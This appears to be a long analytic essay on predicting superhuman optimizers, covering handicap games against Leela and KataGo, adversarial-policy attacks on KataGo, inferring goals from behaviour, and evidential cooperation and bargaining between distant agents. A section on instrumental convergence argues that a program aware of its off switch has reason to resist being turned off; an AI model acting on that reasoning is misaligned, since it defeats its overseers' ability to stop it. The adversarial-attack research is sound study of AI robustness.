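Greater competence makes no difference once both sides know the best play, as in noughts and crosses. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) describes how to establish such a limit for a board of Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Black moves first, and White receives extra points, called the komi. The value *v* of a board is Black's winning margin before komi if both sides play perfectly. A proof that Black can win when the komi is *v* − ½ shows that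 Black can always achieve a margin of at least *v*. A proof that White can win when it is *v* + ½ shows that Black can't force a larger one. A player who follows the first proof as Black will win by at least *v* before komi against any opponent, however strong.

This holds only if the players are limited to moves on the board. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that noughts and crosses against a human is a much richer problem, because a player can distract or bribe the opponent.

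The starting position can also outweigh skill. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program rated above 3,600. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin was rated 2473 when they played in January 2025, so if the two scales are comparable, Leela's expected score in an even game was about 0.998. But Leela played without one of its knights, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Benjamin won the eight-game match 4.5 to 3.5. He won the first two games by keeping the position closed with symmetrical pawns, a kind of position that has long been difficult for chess programs. By the formula, Leela's score corresponds to a rating of about 2430, more than 1,000 points below its rating with all its pieces.

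How much a missing knight matters also depends on the time limit. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's strength without a knight at about 2630 in rapid games, which start at about five minutes a side, and about 2700 in somewhat faster ones. In games of one minute a side plus one second a move, Leela won 178, drew two and lost none against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. That score of 179 out of 180 implies a lead of about 900 points. According to the post, extra time helps the weaker player much more than the side giving up a piece.

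A very large handicap no longer guarantees that the weaker side will win. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost fast matches to Leela by 14 to 2 when it gave up a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it gave up a rook. He had expected the rook to make more of a difference. In slow games, a rook was once obviously enough for a master to beat any program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a November 2025 event with 19 strong players made that doubtful.

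Arbital's page suggests that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving him two extra stones. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, came close to testing this when he played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that the stones were worth about 18 points and that Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect that lead. Shin said KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless, although he thought it might have been a mistake worth about one point. He lost that game but won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he still could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently at that handicap. Three games are too few to settle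 the question, but a forecast based only on KataGo's strength in even games would have been wrong about the match.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

A handicap visibly changes the conditions of a game, but KataGo also lost even games, under the usual rules, to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary had no access to KataGo's internals, but it could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, and it used the results to predict KataGo's replies.

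The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favored the adversary. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

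KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. There was also some theoretical reason to expect KataGo to be robust, because idealized forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Under the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 percent would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating scale can describe all four. A strong Go player on the team then studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones.

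Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many people had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo's record accurately reflected its strength against the opponents it had met, but none of them had been trained to find its blind spots. Predictions of what a strong agent will achieve are less likely to fail in this way when it faces nature or ordinary rivals than when it faces an opponent who has studied it.

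KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but with further training the adversary won 47 percent of games against a defended version from 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defense | Best attacker's win rate when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move |
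|---|---|
| Practice from positions in which a known attack is under way | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo to beat it | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defended programs almost always beat the attacks they had trained against. The new attackers usually won with variations on the ring, including different sizes and shapes that humans find no harder to deal with. They often took far less computation to train than the defenders. One trained with less than 5 percent of its opponent's computation won 81 percent of games when the opponent examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The third defense used a different type of network and still had the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspected the cause was self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that share its habits. They thought training against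 a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program.

### What behavior shows about goals

Suppose that Kasparov always plays winning moves. The obvious explanation is that he wants to win and is good at chess. But he might want to lose and be so confused that he always picks the worst move for losing. Or he might want nothing and follow an enormous list of rules. All three explanations predict the same games, so we could not tell which is right from any record of his games, however long.

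Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify what it wants. The chess example suggests why. A player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal would play the same moves as one who wants to win and always chooses the best. Describing the first player takes hardly more words, since only the goal and the method are reversed. People reject the odd explanation because they assume that grandmasters mostly do what they mean to do, but that assumption doesn't come from the games themselves.

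Whether Kasparov wants to win, wants to lose, or only follows rules makes no difference to someone betting on the game, since he wins in every case. It does matter to someone who wants to do him a favor, such as a trading partner. Letting him win would please him if he wants to win, upset him if he wants to lose, and mean nothing to him if he only follows rules.

Less fanciful explanations can also be hard to tell apart. In the match with Benjamin, Leela could have forced a draw but played a weaker move that kept its winning chances. VnExpress remarked that it seemed to know it had to win. A program that had no information about the match score, and rated a draw as little better than a loss, could have played the same move.

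Dennett's solution is to assume that the agent is rational. If a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the agent knows or wants, and only then doubt its rationality. Stich replies that we don't treat people this way. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. People also want things they have no good reason to want, as when a man with a severe chocolate allergy buys a chocolate bar at the checkout.

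The boy's error could come from his beliefs, his goals or his arithmetic, and the missing two cents don't show which. Stich decides by comparing the boy with himself, since he knows what it is like to make mistakes in arithmetic. He thinks we normally attribute beliefs this way, and that the method stops working with the exotic and the insane, whose thinking is too unlike ours. A much stronger optimizer could be exotic in this sense. We can't picture ourselves making its mistakes, so we can't easily tell them from choices that serve some goal we haven't thought of.

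Some recent work tries to make the intentional stance mathematically exact. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a physical system and a precisely stated decision problem in which the decision maker can't see everything that matters. It checks whether the system's workings are consistent with holding beliefs about the hidden facts and acting optimally on them. It does not test whether treating the system as rational yields good predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), by Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and others, attributes goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, systems that behave partly at random.

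Such a check can rule a goal out, but several goals may pass it. An agent that cares equally about every outcome acts optimally whatever it does, so any behavior is consistent with complete indifference. An observer therefore needs some other reason to prefer a more interesting interpretation, such as that it predicts something new, which the lectern's supposed beliefs did not do.

### Means that serve many goals

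An observer who can't tell what an agent wants may still be able to predict some of what it will do. Arbital gives the example of a program that understands that it has an off switch. Whatever its goal is, the program is less likely to achieve it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. The idea that agents with very different goals have reason to use the same means is called instrumental convergence. Dennett similarly derived the desires for food, security, wealth and power from the desires to survive and procreate.

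A simple inequality explains part of this. Let A be a set of options and B a larger set that contains all of A and some others. For any payoff U,

max U over B ≥ max U over A,

because the best option in A is still available in B. This holds for every possible goal, so no agent has a reason to prefer A if keeping the extra options costs nothing and doesn't change how others treat it.

Suppose a road forks, with one town down the left branch and nine down the right, and a traveler wants to reach one of the ten. An observer who thinks each town is equally likely to be the destination should expect a right turn with probability 0.9. Unlike the passenger on the way to the airport, this observer can predict the first turn but has only a one in ten chance of guessing the destination.

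The remedy is therefore partial, because it suggests that a capable agent will try to survive and gather resources but does not show what it will use them for. It also depends on how common different goals are. If most travelers want the town on the left, the observer's forecast is wrong, and someone who wants to die, like a suicidal writer in one of Stich's examples, has no use for survival. Gaining extra options also usually takes effort or resources, and an agent with a modest goal may not think that worthwhile.

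### A partner with no record

Two agents in regions that cannot exchange signals have never seen each other act, so they have no ratings or past games to go on and no behavior from which to infer a goal. Neither has a blueprint of the other. They also cannot observe each other's surroundings, whereas Dennett's traveler could look around the distant planet and see what threatened its inhabitants.

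An agent that arose through selection, a long process of reproduction and competition, is probably good at whatever helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. But an observer who can't see the agent's surroundings doesn't know what that was, and has to assume that such a process took place. Because of instrumental convergence, the agent probably values resources it can use and would rather not be destroyed. The observer might also estimate what such agents want on average without knowing what any one of them wants.

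Dennett thought that because his aliens are rational, we could also assume they believe the truths of logic, as we do, before learning anything else about them. This would let agents who can't communicate rely on reaching the same conclusions. But Stich points out that nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. He imagines a safety engineer whose data logically implied that his factory was in danger, but who could not have known this because the theorem needed to show it was proved only six months after the explosion. A stronger optimizer may likewise have worked out consequences that the weaker one has not, even if both accept the same logic.

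## What a cooperator must know about its partner

An agent with so little evidence about a distant partner needs to know which facts about it matter. Suppose she is considering whether to pursue the partner's goal in her own region instead of hers. On the payoffs used so far, this costs her 1, and she receives 2 if the partner does the same for her. To think it worthwhile, she has to believe five things:

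- The partner exists.
- The partner values what she can give it.
- The partner is able to produce what she values.
- The partner's cooperation depends on hers.
- They both have the same terms in mind.

Ordinary traders rarely think about most of these, because they can see the other party, ask what it wants and hold on to the goods until it pays. An agent without contact has to infer all five. An outcome-level prediction takes the partner's goal, competence and surroundings as inputs, so she can't use it to establish that the partner exists or what it values. It is most useful for judging what the partner can produce and least useful for judging whether the partner's cooperation depends on hers, which is the question that determines her decision.

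### How much dependence is enough

Cooperating is worth 2*p* to her and defecting 1 + 2*q*, where *p* and *q* are again the partner's chances of cooperating if she cooperates and if she defects. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

2*p* ≥ 1 + 2*q*, or equivalently *p* − *q* ≥ ½.

The difference *p* − *q* is the partner's responsiveness. It is 1 for a partner that always does what she does and 0 for a partner whose choice is independent of hers. When she cooperates, she gives up 1 for certain, and her chance of receiving 2 is *p* − *q* higher. If she gave up *c* by cooperating and gained *b* from the partner's cooperation, she would need *p* − *q* to be at least *c*/*b* to break even on average.

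The partner's overall willingness to cooperate doesn't appear in the condition. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.6, she gets more by defecting (2.2) than by cooperating (1.9), even though her partner will very probably cooperate. If *p* is only 0.55 and *q* is 0, she gets more by cooperating (1.1) than by defecting (1).

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) states an equivalent condition. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Each prisoner therefore faces Newcomb's problem, with her partner as the predictor. The partner needn't form any belief about her, as long as the partner's choice is evidence about hers. Lewis averages the probability that the two choose alike if she takes the $1,000 and the probability that they choose alike if she leaves it, and calls the result the estimated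 reliability. Evidential reasoning favors leaving the $1,000 if this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the $1,000,000. With Lewis's payoffs the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. With the payoffs used here, *r* is ½ and the threshold is 0.75. This is the same condition as before, because the average equals (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2.

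Lewis would take the thousand dollars no matter how alike the prisoners were, because each prisoner is a thousand dollars better off taking it whatever the other does. Someone who agrees with him would not cooperate, whatever they believed about an unseen partner.

Biologists use the same inequality to explain how cooperation evolves. Hamilton's rule predicts that natural selection will favor cooperation if relatedness times benefit is greater than cost. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines relatedness as the probability that a cooperator is matched with a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector is matched with a cooperator. For full siblings it is ½, so the rule predicts that they will cooperate when the benefit is more than twice the cost, as *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* notes. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so cooperating breaks even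 when the partner's choice is tied to the agent's as closely as full siblings' behavior is in Hamilton's rule. Siblings get this link by inheritance, without having to predict anything.

A single number is enough only because cooperating here lowers the player's own payoff by a fixed amount, and raises the partner's by a fixed amount, whatever the partner does. With the steeper payoffs that Hofstadter offered his friends, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3*p* is at least 1 + 4*q*. If the partner never cooperates with defectors, *p* needs to be only a third, but if the partner cooperates with defectors half the time, *p* has to be 1.

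### Existence, values and ability

A cooperator's doubts about its partner reduce the partner's effective responsiveness. If the partner doesn't exist, she gets nothing from it whatever she does, so she has to multiply both *p* and *q* by the probability that it exists. If the partner would be certain to match her choice, she breaks even at a 50 percent chance that it exists. Doubts about whether it reasons in the right way or has worked out what she values have the same effect. If she has three independent doubts and is 80 percent confident on each, a perfectly responsive partner has an effective responsiveness of 0.51. A fourth such doubt lowers it to 0.41, and she should defect. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reaches a similar result in a more general model, where being unsure that another agent uses the right decision procedure has the same effect as giving that agent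 less weight.

Predicting what a strong optimizer will achieve doesn't help a cooperator work out whether that optimizer exists. For example, anyone who predicts that Kasparov will win a chess game already knows that he is playing.

It doesn't help much with values either, and a mistake about values can ruin the trade. The partner has its own version of the condition, which compares what it gives up by cooperating with what it gains from her help. Responsiveness can't be more than 1, so if the partner would give up more than it gains, it does better to defect even if she is certain to do whatever it does. Instrumental convergence suggests that most capable agents want resources, but she can't send resources to another region. She can only use her own region to make whatever the partner wants resources for, so she needs to know its final goal. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision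 Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that we can get at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators value. That evidence is more useful when their goals are less specific. A rough guess is more likely to satisfy a partner that wants happy creatures of some kind than one that wants a particular arrangement of matter.

Predicting outcomes helps a cooperator judge her partner's ability. If a much stronger partner set out to serve her goal, she could expect a good result without knowing how the partner would achieve it, just as a passenger can expect to reach the airport without knowing the driver's route. The partner might be worse at pursuing her goal than its own, but many of its skills would carry over.

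The more able the partner is to help, the less responsive it has to be. If its help were worth 10 to her instead of 2, a responsiveness of 0.1 would be enough. Lewis's prisoners, who can give each other a thousand times what they give up, need only 0.001. But if her choice is no evidence about the partner's, no benefit is large enough, because she can expect the same benefit if she defects.

Suppose the stronger partner loses 1 by helping, and the most the weaker agent can offer is worth 1.25 to it. It should then cooperate only if her responsiveness to its choice is at least 0.8. Her choice can depend on the partner's because the two reason alike or because she has predicted what it will choose. Very unequal agents may not reason alike, and the weaker one is bad at predicting the stronger, so trade between them is easiest when the stronger one loses almost nothing by helping.

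### Partners who do at least as well

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural counterpart to "Kasparov will win" is "my partner will do at least as well as I do". The table gives the results against three kinds of partner, with the agent's payoff first.

| Partner | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Cooperate |
| **Unconditional defector** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | Defect |
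| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | Defect |

The prediction is true of both the conditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, whatever she does, but she should cooperate only with the conditional cooperator.

She can come out ahead only by defecting while the partner cooperates, so if she is sure of the prediction that the partner will always do at least as well as she does, she is sure that *q* is 0. That rules out the unconditional cooperator, but *p* could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, and when *q* is 0 she should cooperate only if *p* is at least ½.

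She might instead be told that the partner will cooperate. If that is all she knows, and she has no reason to think that her own choice bears on it, she should defect and get 3 instead of 2. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh reasoned this way. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, a 30 percent chance that it is a conditional cooperator and a 10 percent chance that it is an unconditional defector. Then *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.2. The responsiveness is 0.3, which is the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator. An unconditional cooperator adds the same amount to her payoff whatever she does, so evidence that the partner is one raises her expected payoff without giving her a reason to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which studies agents that know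 how similar they are, points out that policies that always cooperate can't sustain cooperation in the dilemma, because anyone playing against them does better by defecting.

A real conditional cooperator would sometimes misjudge her. If it guesses her choice correctly with probability *a* whichever choice she makes, then *p* is *a* and *q* is 1 − *a*, and she should cooperate if *a* is at least 0.75. A much stronger partner could probably predict her at least that well. But that skill would not be evidence that it rewards cooperation, since an unconditional defector could predict her equally well and ignore the prediction.

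Research on repeated games makes the same distinction. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, divide most of the classical strategies into "partners", which achieve mutual cooperation, and "rivals", which never let the other player become better off. They also searched exhaustively and found strategies that belong to both classes. One of these, CAPRI, is named for its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes such "friendly rivals" as cooperating fully with their own kind while never letting anyone earn more than they do. A strategy that always defects is also a rival, so someone who knows only that the other player is a rival can't tell whether it will ever cooperate.

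A strategy is a partner because of how it responds to the other player. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024), anyone who plays against a partner strategy gets the highest payoff by cooperating fully. Over many rounds, a player can test this by cooperating and seeing how the other responds, but two agents who each choose once and never learn what the other did can't run that test.

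### Why chess misleads

In chess the two players' scores add up to 1, so a forecast of Kasparov's score is also a forecast of his opponent's. When a driver takes a passenger to the airport, the passenger succeeds if the driver does. In both cases, we can predict how one side will fare if we know how the other will fare and whether the two are rivals or allies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. When the partner's payoff rises from 1 to 2, the cooperator's also rises from 1 to 2, but when the partner's rises from 2 to 3, hers falls from 2 to 0. A forecast that the partner will get at least 2 therefore covers both mutual cooperation and her own worst result. The better she thinks the partner is at getting what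 it wants, the more confident she can be in that forecast, but this doesn't help her tell which of the two results to expect.

In chess or Go, a player who can prove the best result she can force doesn't need to predict her opponent, and she loses nothing by playing safe against a perfect one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safe choice is to defect, which guarantees her at least 1, but she could get 2 with a conditional cooperator, however strong that partner is. If she is wrong about how a strong partner will respond, she can therefore lose half of what she could have had, or all of it if she cooperates with a defector.

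### Agreeing on terms

The prisoner's dilemma allows only one fair deal, because each side either cooperates or doesn't. Agents that control whole regions could divide their efforts in many ways, and each would need to know which division the other intended.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, players who want to cooperate can disagree about the terms if they can cooperate some of the time. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, with a suitable measure of similarity, any outcome that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium. In one such outcome, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. The first gets 4/3 and the second gets 7/3, while mutual defection would give each of them 1. But if one player cooperates only on these terms and the other only on equal terms, both may defect although both wanted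 to cooperate.

They might avoid this if there were one set of terms that both would think of. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the terms that give the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Equal terms give each side a gain of 1 and a product of 1. The lopsided terms give gains of 1/3 and 4/3 and a product of 4/9, so the rule picks equal terms. Its weakness is that it measures gains from what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when nobody is actually bargaining. That could be what each side would do if it pursued only its own goal, or what each would threaten to do to get better terms. With threats as the starting point, the rule sometimes leaves one side worse off than if there had been no cooperation.

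Expecting the partner to do well doesn't identify the terms of cooperation, since the partner does well under either set. Similar agents have an easier time because the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric and the measure of similarity is reasonable. A weak agent and a strong one with different resources can't rely on this symmetry.

### A prediction for each choice

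Someone who thinks outcome-level predictions are enough has a good reply to the comparison of partners. The agent in that comparison predicted one fact that would hold whatever she did, but she should have predicted what both sides would get from each action she could take. If she is confident that each will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, she should cooperate, and she doesn't need to know anything else about the partner.

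A cooperator can predict whose goal its partner's region will end up serving without predicting any of the partner's moves. It could be confident in this prediction even if a strong partner transformed the region by methods the cooperator couldn't follow.

But in this game each of the four possible results comes from a different pair of choices, so predicting that both will get 2 if she cooperates means predicting that the partner will cooperate if she does. Her two predictions are therefore equivalent to *p* and *q*, and together they describe the partner's policy, the rule by which its choice varies with hers. This description is very coarse, since it sorts everything the partner might do into serving her goal or not, but it still captures how the result depends on her.

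The predictions about Kasparov and the drive to the airport are reliable because the result hardly depends on the circumstances. But a trader needs the result to depend on her own choice, and she needs to know how. She can learn very little about that from knowing that an agent gets what it wants under almost any conditions.

The cooperator also needs evidence about how her partner decides when its choice may be linked to someone else's, because its goals and competence don't determine whether it will cooperate. Imagine two partners with the same goal, the same skills and identical regions. One reasons as Lewis does, sees that its choice can't affect hers, and defects. The other treats its choice as linked to hers and cooperates if it expects her to. An observer would predict that both could build the same things and play chess equally well, but *p* is 0 for the first and close to 1 for the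 second.

That evidence can be less than a full description of the partner. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lets each player learn only a single noisy number for how much their policies differ. In one example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so that player cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. On the payoffs used here, the player who lowered its threshold gains 0.2 by defecting more often and loses 0.2 because the other does too, so it breaks even. The other's cooperation falls by half as much as its own, which is a responsiveness of one half. If the other's cooperation were worth 3 instead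 of 2, lowering the threshold would leave the player 0.1 worse off.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that players who see only a single number measuring how similar they are can reach every cooperative result they could reach by reading each other's programs. If the number carries no information, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Similarly, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that if the agents' choices are independent and the benefits each gets from the others' actions add up separately, every agent pursues only its own goal, even if it would have acted on a correlation.

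A cooperator needs only a little information about its partner's policy, but it has to be the right information. In the similarity model, the players might get it from a mediator or from knowing that the same code base produced them both. An agent that can't observe its partner has neither source, but it might still hope to infer the policy from the partner's competence. Two conditional cooperators can get 2 each, while two defectors get 1 each, so an agent that is very good at getting what it wants might be expected to find a way to get the higher payoff.

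## The argument that strong optimizers will find a way to cooperate

Yudkowsky began developing his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences (agents far more capable than any human) who knew each other well could do no better than defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He didn't know what they would do instead, but he suspected that they would find a way to a higher payoff.

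In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated the point with the programmer George Hotz. In his account, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz calls the disagreement empirical. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent AIs could reach mutual cooperation because they would have every reason to look for a solution and would be smart enough to find one. Hotz is 99 percent sure that two complex systems with limited time could not.

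The argument does not depend on goodwill between the agents. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that four billion people have a fatal disease, and that a machine from another dimension wants to make paperclips out of the only substance that cures it. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance, and they will never meet again. The payoffs are the ones used here, in billions of lives for the humans and in paperclips for the machine. If both cooperate, the humans save two billion lives and the machine gets two paperclips. The humans would much rather save three billion and leave the machine with nothing, and the machine cares as little about lives as they do about paperclips. Yudkowsky still thinks two such agents can sometimes both cooperate, as long as each will cooperate if it expects the other to. The argument from competence tries to show, rather than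 assume, that strong agents would cooperate on that condition.

### From competence to cooperation

The argument has four steps:

1. Both agents would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.
2. Some method exists by which they could secure this gain, even if nobody knows it yet.
3. Strong enough optimizers will find such a method and use it.
4. An observer can therefore predict that they will cooperate without knowing the method.

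This is very like the prediction about the drive to the airport, with an unknown method in place of the unknown route.

The claim that a method of cooperating exists has good theoretical support. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* cites a 2010 theorem by Kalai and others about efficient outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Suppose the players know each other's payoffs, share a source of randomness, and can each make a commitment that depends on the other's. Then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is such an outcome.

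According to Clifton, players who hide their strength or their aims can also reach an efficient equilibrium if they can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to an agreement. That helps with one of Hotz's objections, that source code is the last thing he would show to someone he was negotiating with. Two AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. But agents who can't exchange anything would have to simulate each other or prove things about each other instead. Hotz accepts that proofs work for certain simple programs but doubts that they would work for practical ones.

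The argument is most explicit in the example of two traders, one who values time and one who values space. Suppose that each trader's region is equally likely to be rich in time or in space, and that a region is worth 2 to the trader who values what it is rich in and 1 to the other. If both traders always keep their own regions, each expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If they use every region for whichever trader gets more from it, each expects 1 from its own region and 1 from the other's, or 2 in all. The argument is that trading is optimal among all possible programs, so both traders will turn out to be running programs that trade.

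But the best program for the time-lover depends on which program the space-lover is running. If the space-lover would trade regardless, the time-lover does best by keeping its own region, and expects 2.5. A search through all possible programs selects the trading program only if the space-lover's program responds to the result of that search. The example assumes unlimited computing power, which makes the search possible but doesn't ensure that the space-lover's program responds to it.

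### Predicting a bargain without hearing it

Economists predict the results of negotiations without predicting what anyone will say. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them has the legal right. Suppose a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Running it is worth 8 to the confectioner, and quiet is worth 5 to the doctor. The machinery will run in either case. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay her between 5 and 8 to give it up, and if he has a right to make noise, she can't offer him enough to stop.

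An observer who knows the two values can predict that he will buy from her, but not whether he will pay 5.10 or 7.90. The Coase theorem also assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that each can rely on the other to keep the deal. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly. Agents who can't communicate can't bargain, so for them the theorem assumes what the argument needs to establish.

The Nash bargaining solution, the rule of the largest product of gains, does predict a division once we know each side's fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the four conditions that single out this rule:

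- The result is efficient.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Measuring either side's payoffs on a different scale changes nothing.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

Suppose two parties, A and B, can divide ten units if they agree.

| A's fallback | B's fallback | Nash division (A/B) | Gains over fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5/5 | 5 and 5 |
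| 4 | 0 | 7/3 | 3 and 3 |
| 10 | 0 | No bargain | None |

When A's fallback is 4, only six units are left to gain. A 7/3 division gives each side a gain of 3, for a product of 9, while 6/4 and 8/2 both have a product of 8. When A can get all ten units alone, any division that gives B something leaves A worse off. The observer needs to know only what each side wants and what it could get alone. However, the four conditions describe a reasonable settlement, and real bargainers may not meet them.

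When armed parties meet, A might have a fallback of 4 because it could seize four units by force. Slate Star Codex describes two superintelligences that meet in space and agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into a single agent that pursues their goals in a 60–40 mix. Separated partners can't seize anything from each other, so a partner's strength consists of its resources and its skill at modelling others.

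Suppose the stronger partner's region is four times as large as the weaker agent's. Hers is worth 1 to her and 2 to the partner, while the partner's is worth 4 to the partner and 8 to her. If neither helps, she gets 1 and the partner gets 4. The partner won't swap whole regions, since it would end up with only 2. But if she gives her whole region and the partner gives a quarter of its own, she gets 2 and the partner gets 5. They give up equal amounts and each gains 1. The Nash solution is different. It has the partner give five-sixteenths of its region, so that she gets 2.5 and the partner gets 4.75, because gains of 1.5 and 0.75 have a larger product than gains of 1 and 1. Both would be happy with either arrangement compared with none, but she does better under the Nash solution and the partner does better giving a quarter. (A partner with nothing to gain from her region would not take part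 at all.)

### Too many efficient outcomes

An observer who is sure that strong optimizers never waste a joint gain can rule out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not the other three outcomes. All three are efficient, even the two in which one side defects and gets 3 while the other gets 0, because any change that helped one side would hurt the other. An agent strong enough to avoid mutual defection, which gives each side 1, may also be strong enough to exploit the other side and get 3.

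*predictable defect cooperate*, a post on LessWrong, gives a toy example of this. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. An agent is equally likely to meet a conditional cooperator or an unconditional one. If it can't tell which it has met, it averages 5 by always cooperating and 6 by always defecting. If it can tell, it cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and averages 7.5. An agent that becomes better at modelling others therefore goes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation with the conditional cooperator, but it still exploits the unconditional one.

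The prediction is safer if the two agents are equally strong and know it, as in Yudkowsky's original case, because neither can then expect to exploit the other. They still have to settle on the same method, so having more methods available can make success less likely, whereas having more routes to the airport makes the driver's arrival more certain. If ten methods of cooperation would work and each agent picks one at random, they match one time in ten. A Schelling point, which is a choice people make without communicating because they expect others to make it too, would solve this problem. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that the Nash solution may serve as a good Schelling point.

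Finding such a point is easiest when the agents don't care which method they use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) contrasts these pure coordination problems with bargaining problems, in which each side prefers a different efficient outcome and can usually cite a principle in its favor. The principles all lead to the same result when the bargaining problem is symmetric, but in asymmetric problems they rule out only some unreasonable results and can leave several that reasonable parties would disagree about. In the trade between a large region and a small one, which is asymmetric, equal sacrifice and the Nash solution give different answers. Better reasoning about each principle would not help, since both parties may already fully understand the two principles.

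### Commitment races

Parties that prefer different divisions have a reason to fix their demands early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, begins with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo considers agents that judge every choice by its expected consequences and disregard how the situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, so they gain by threatening each other first.

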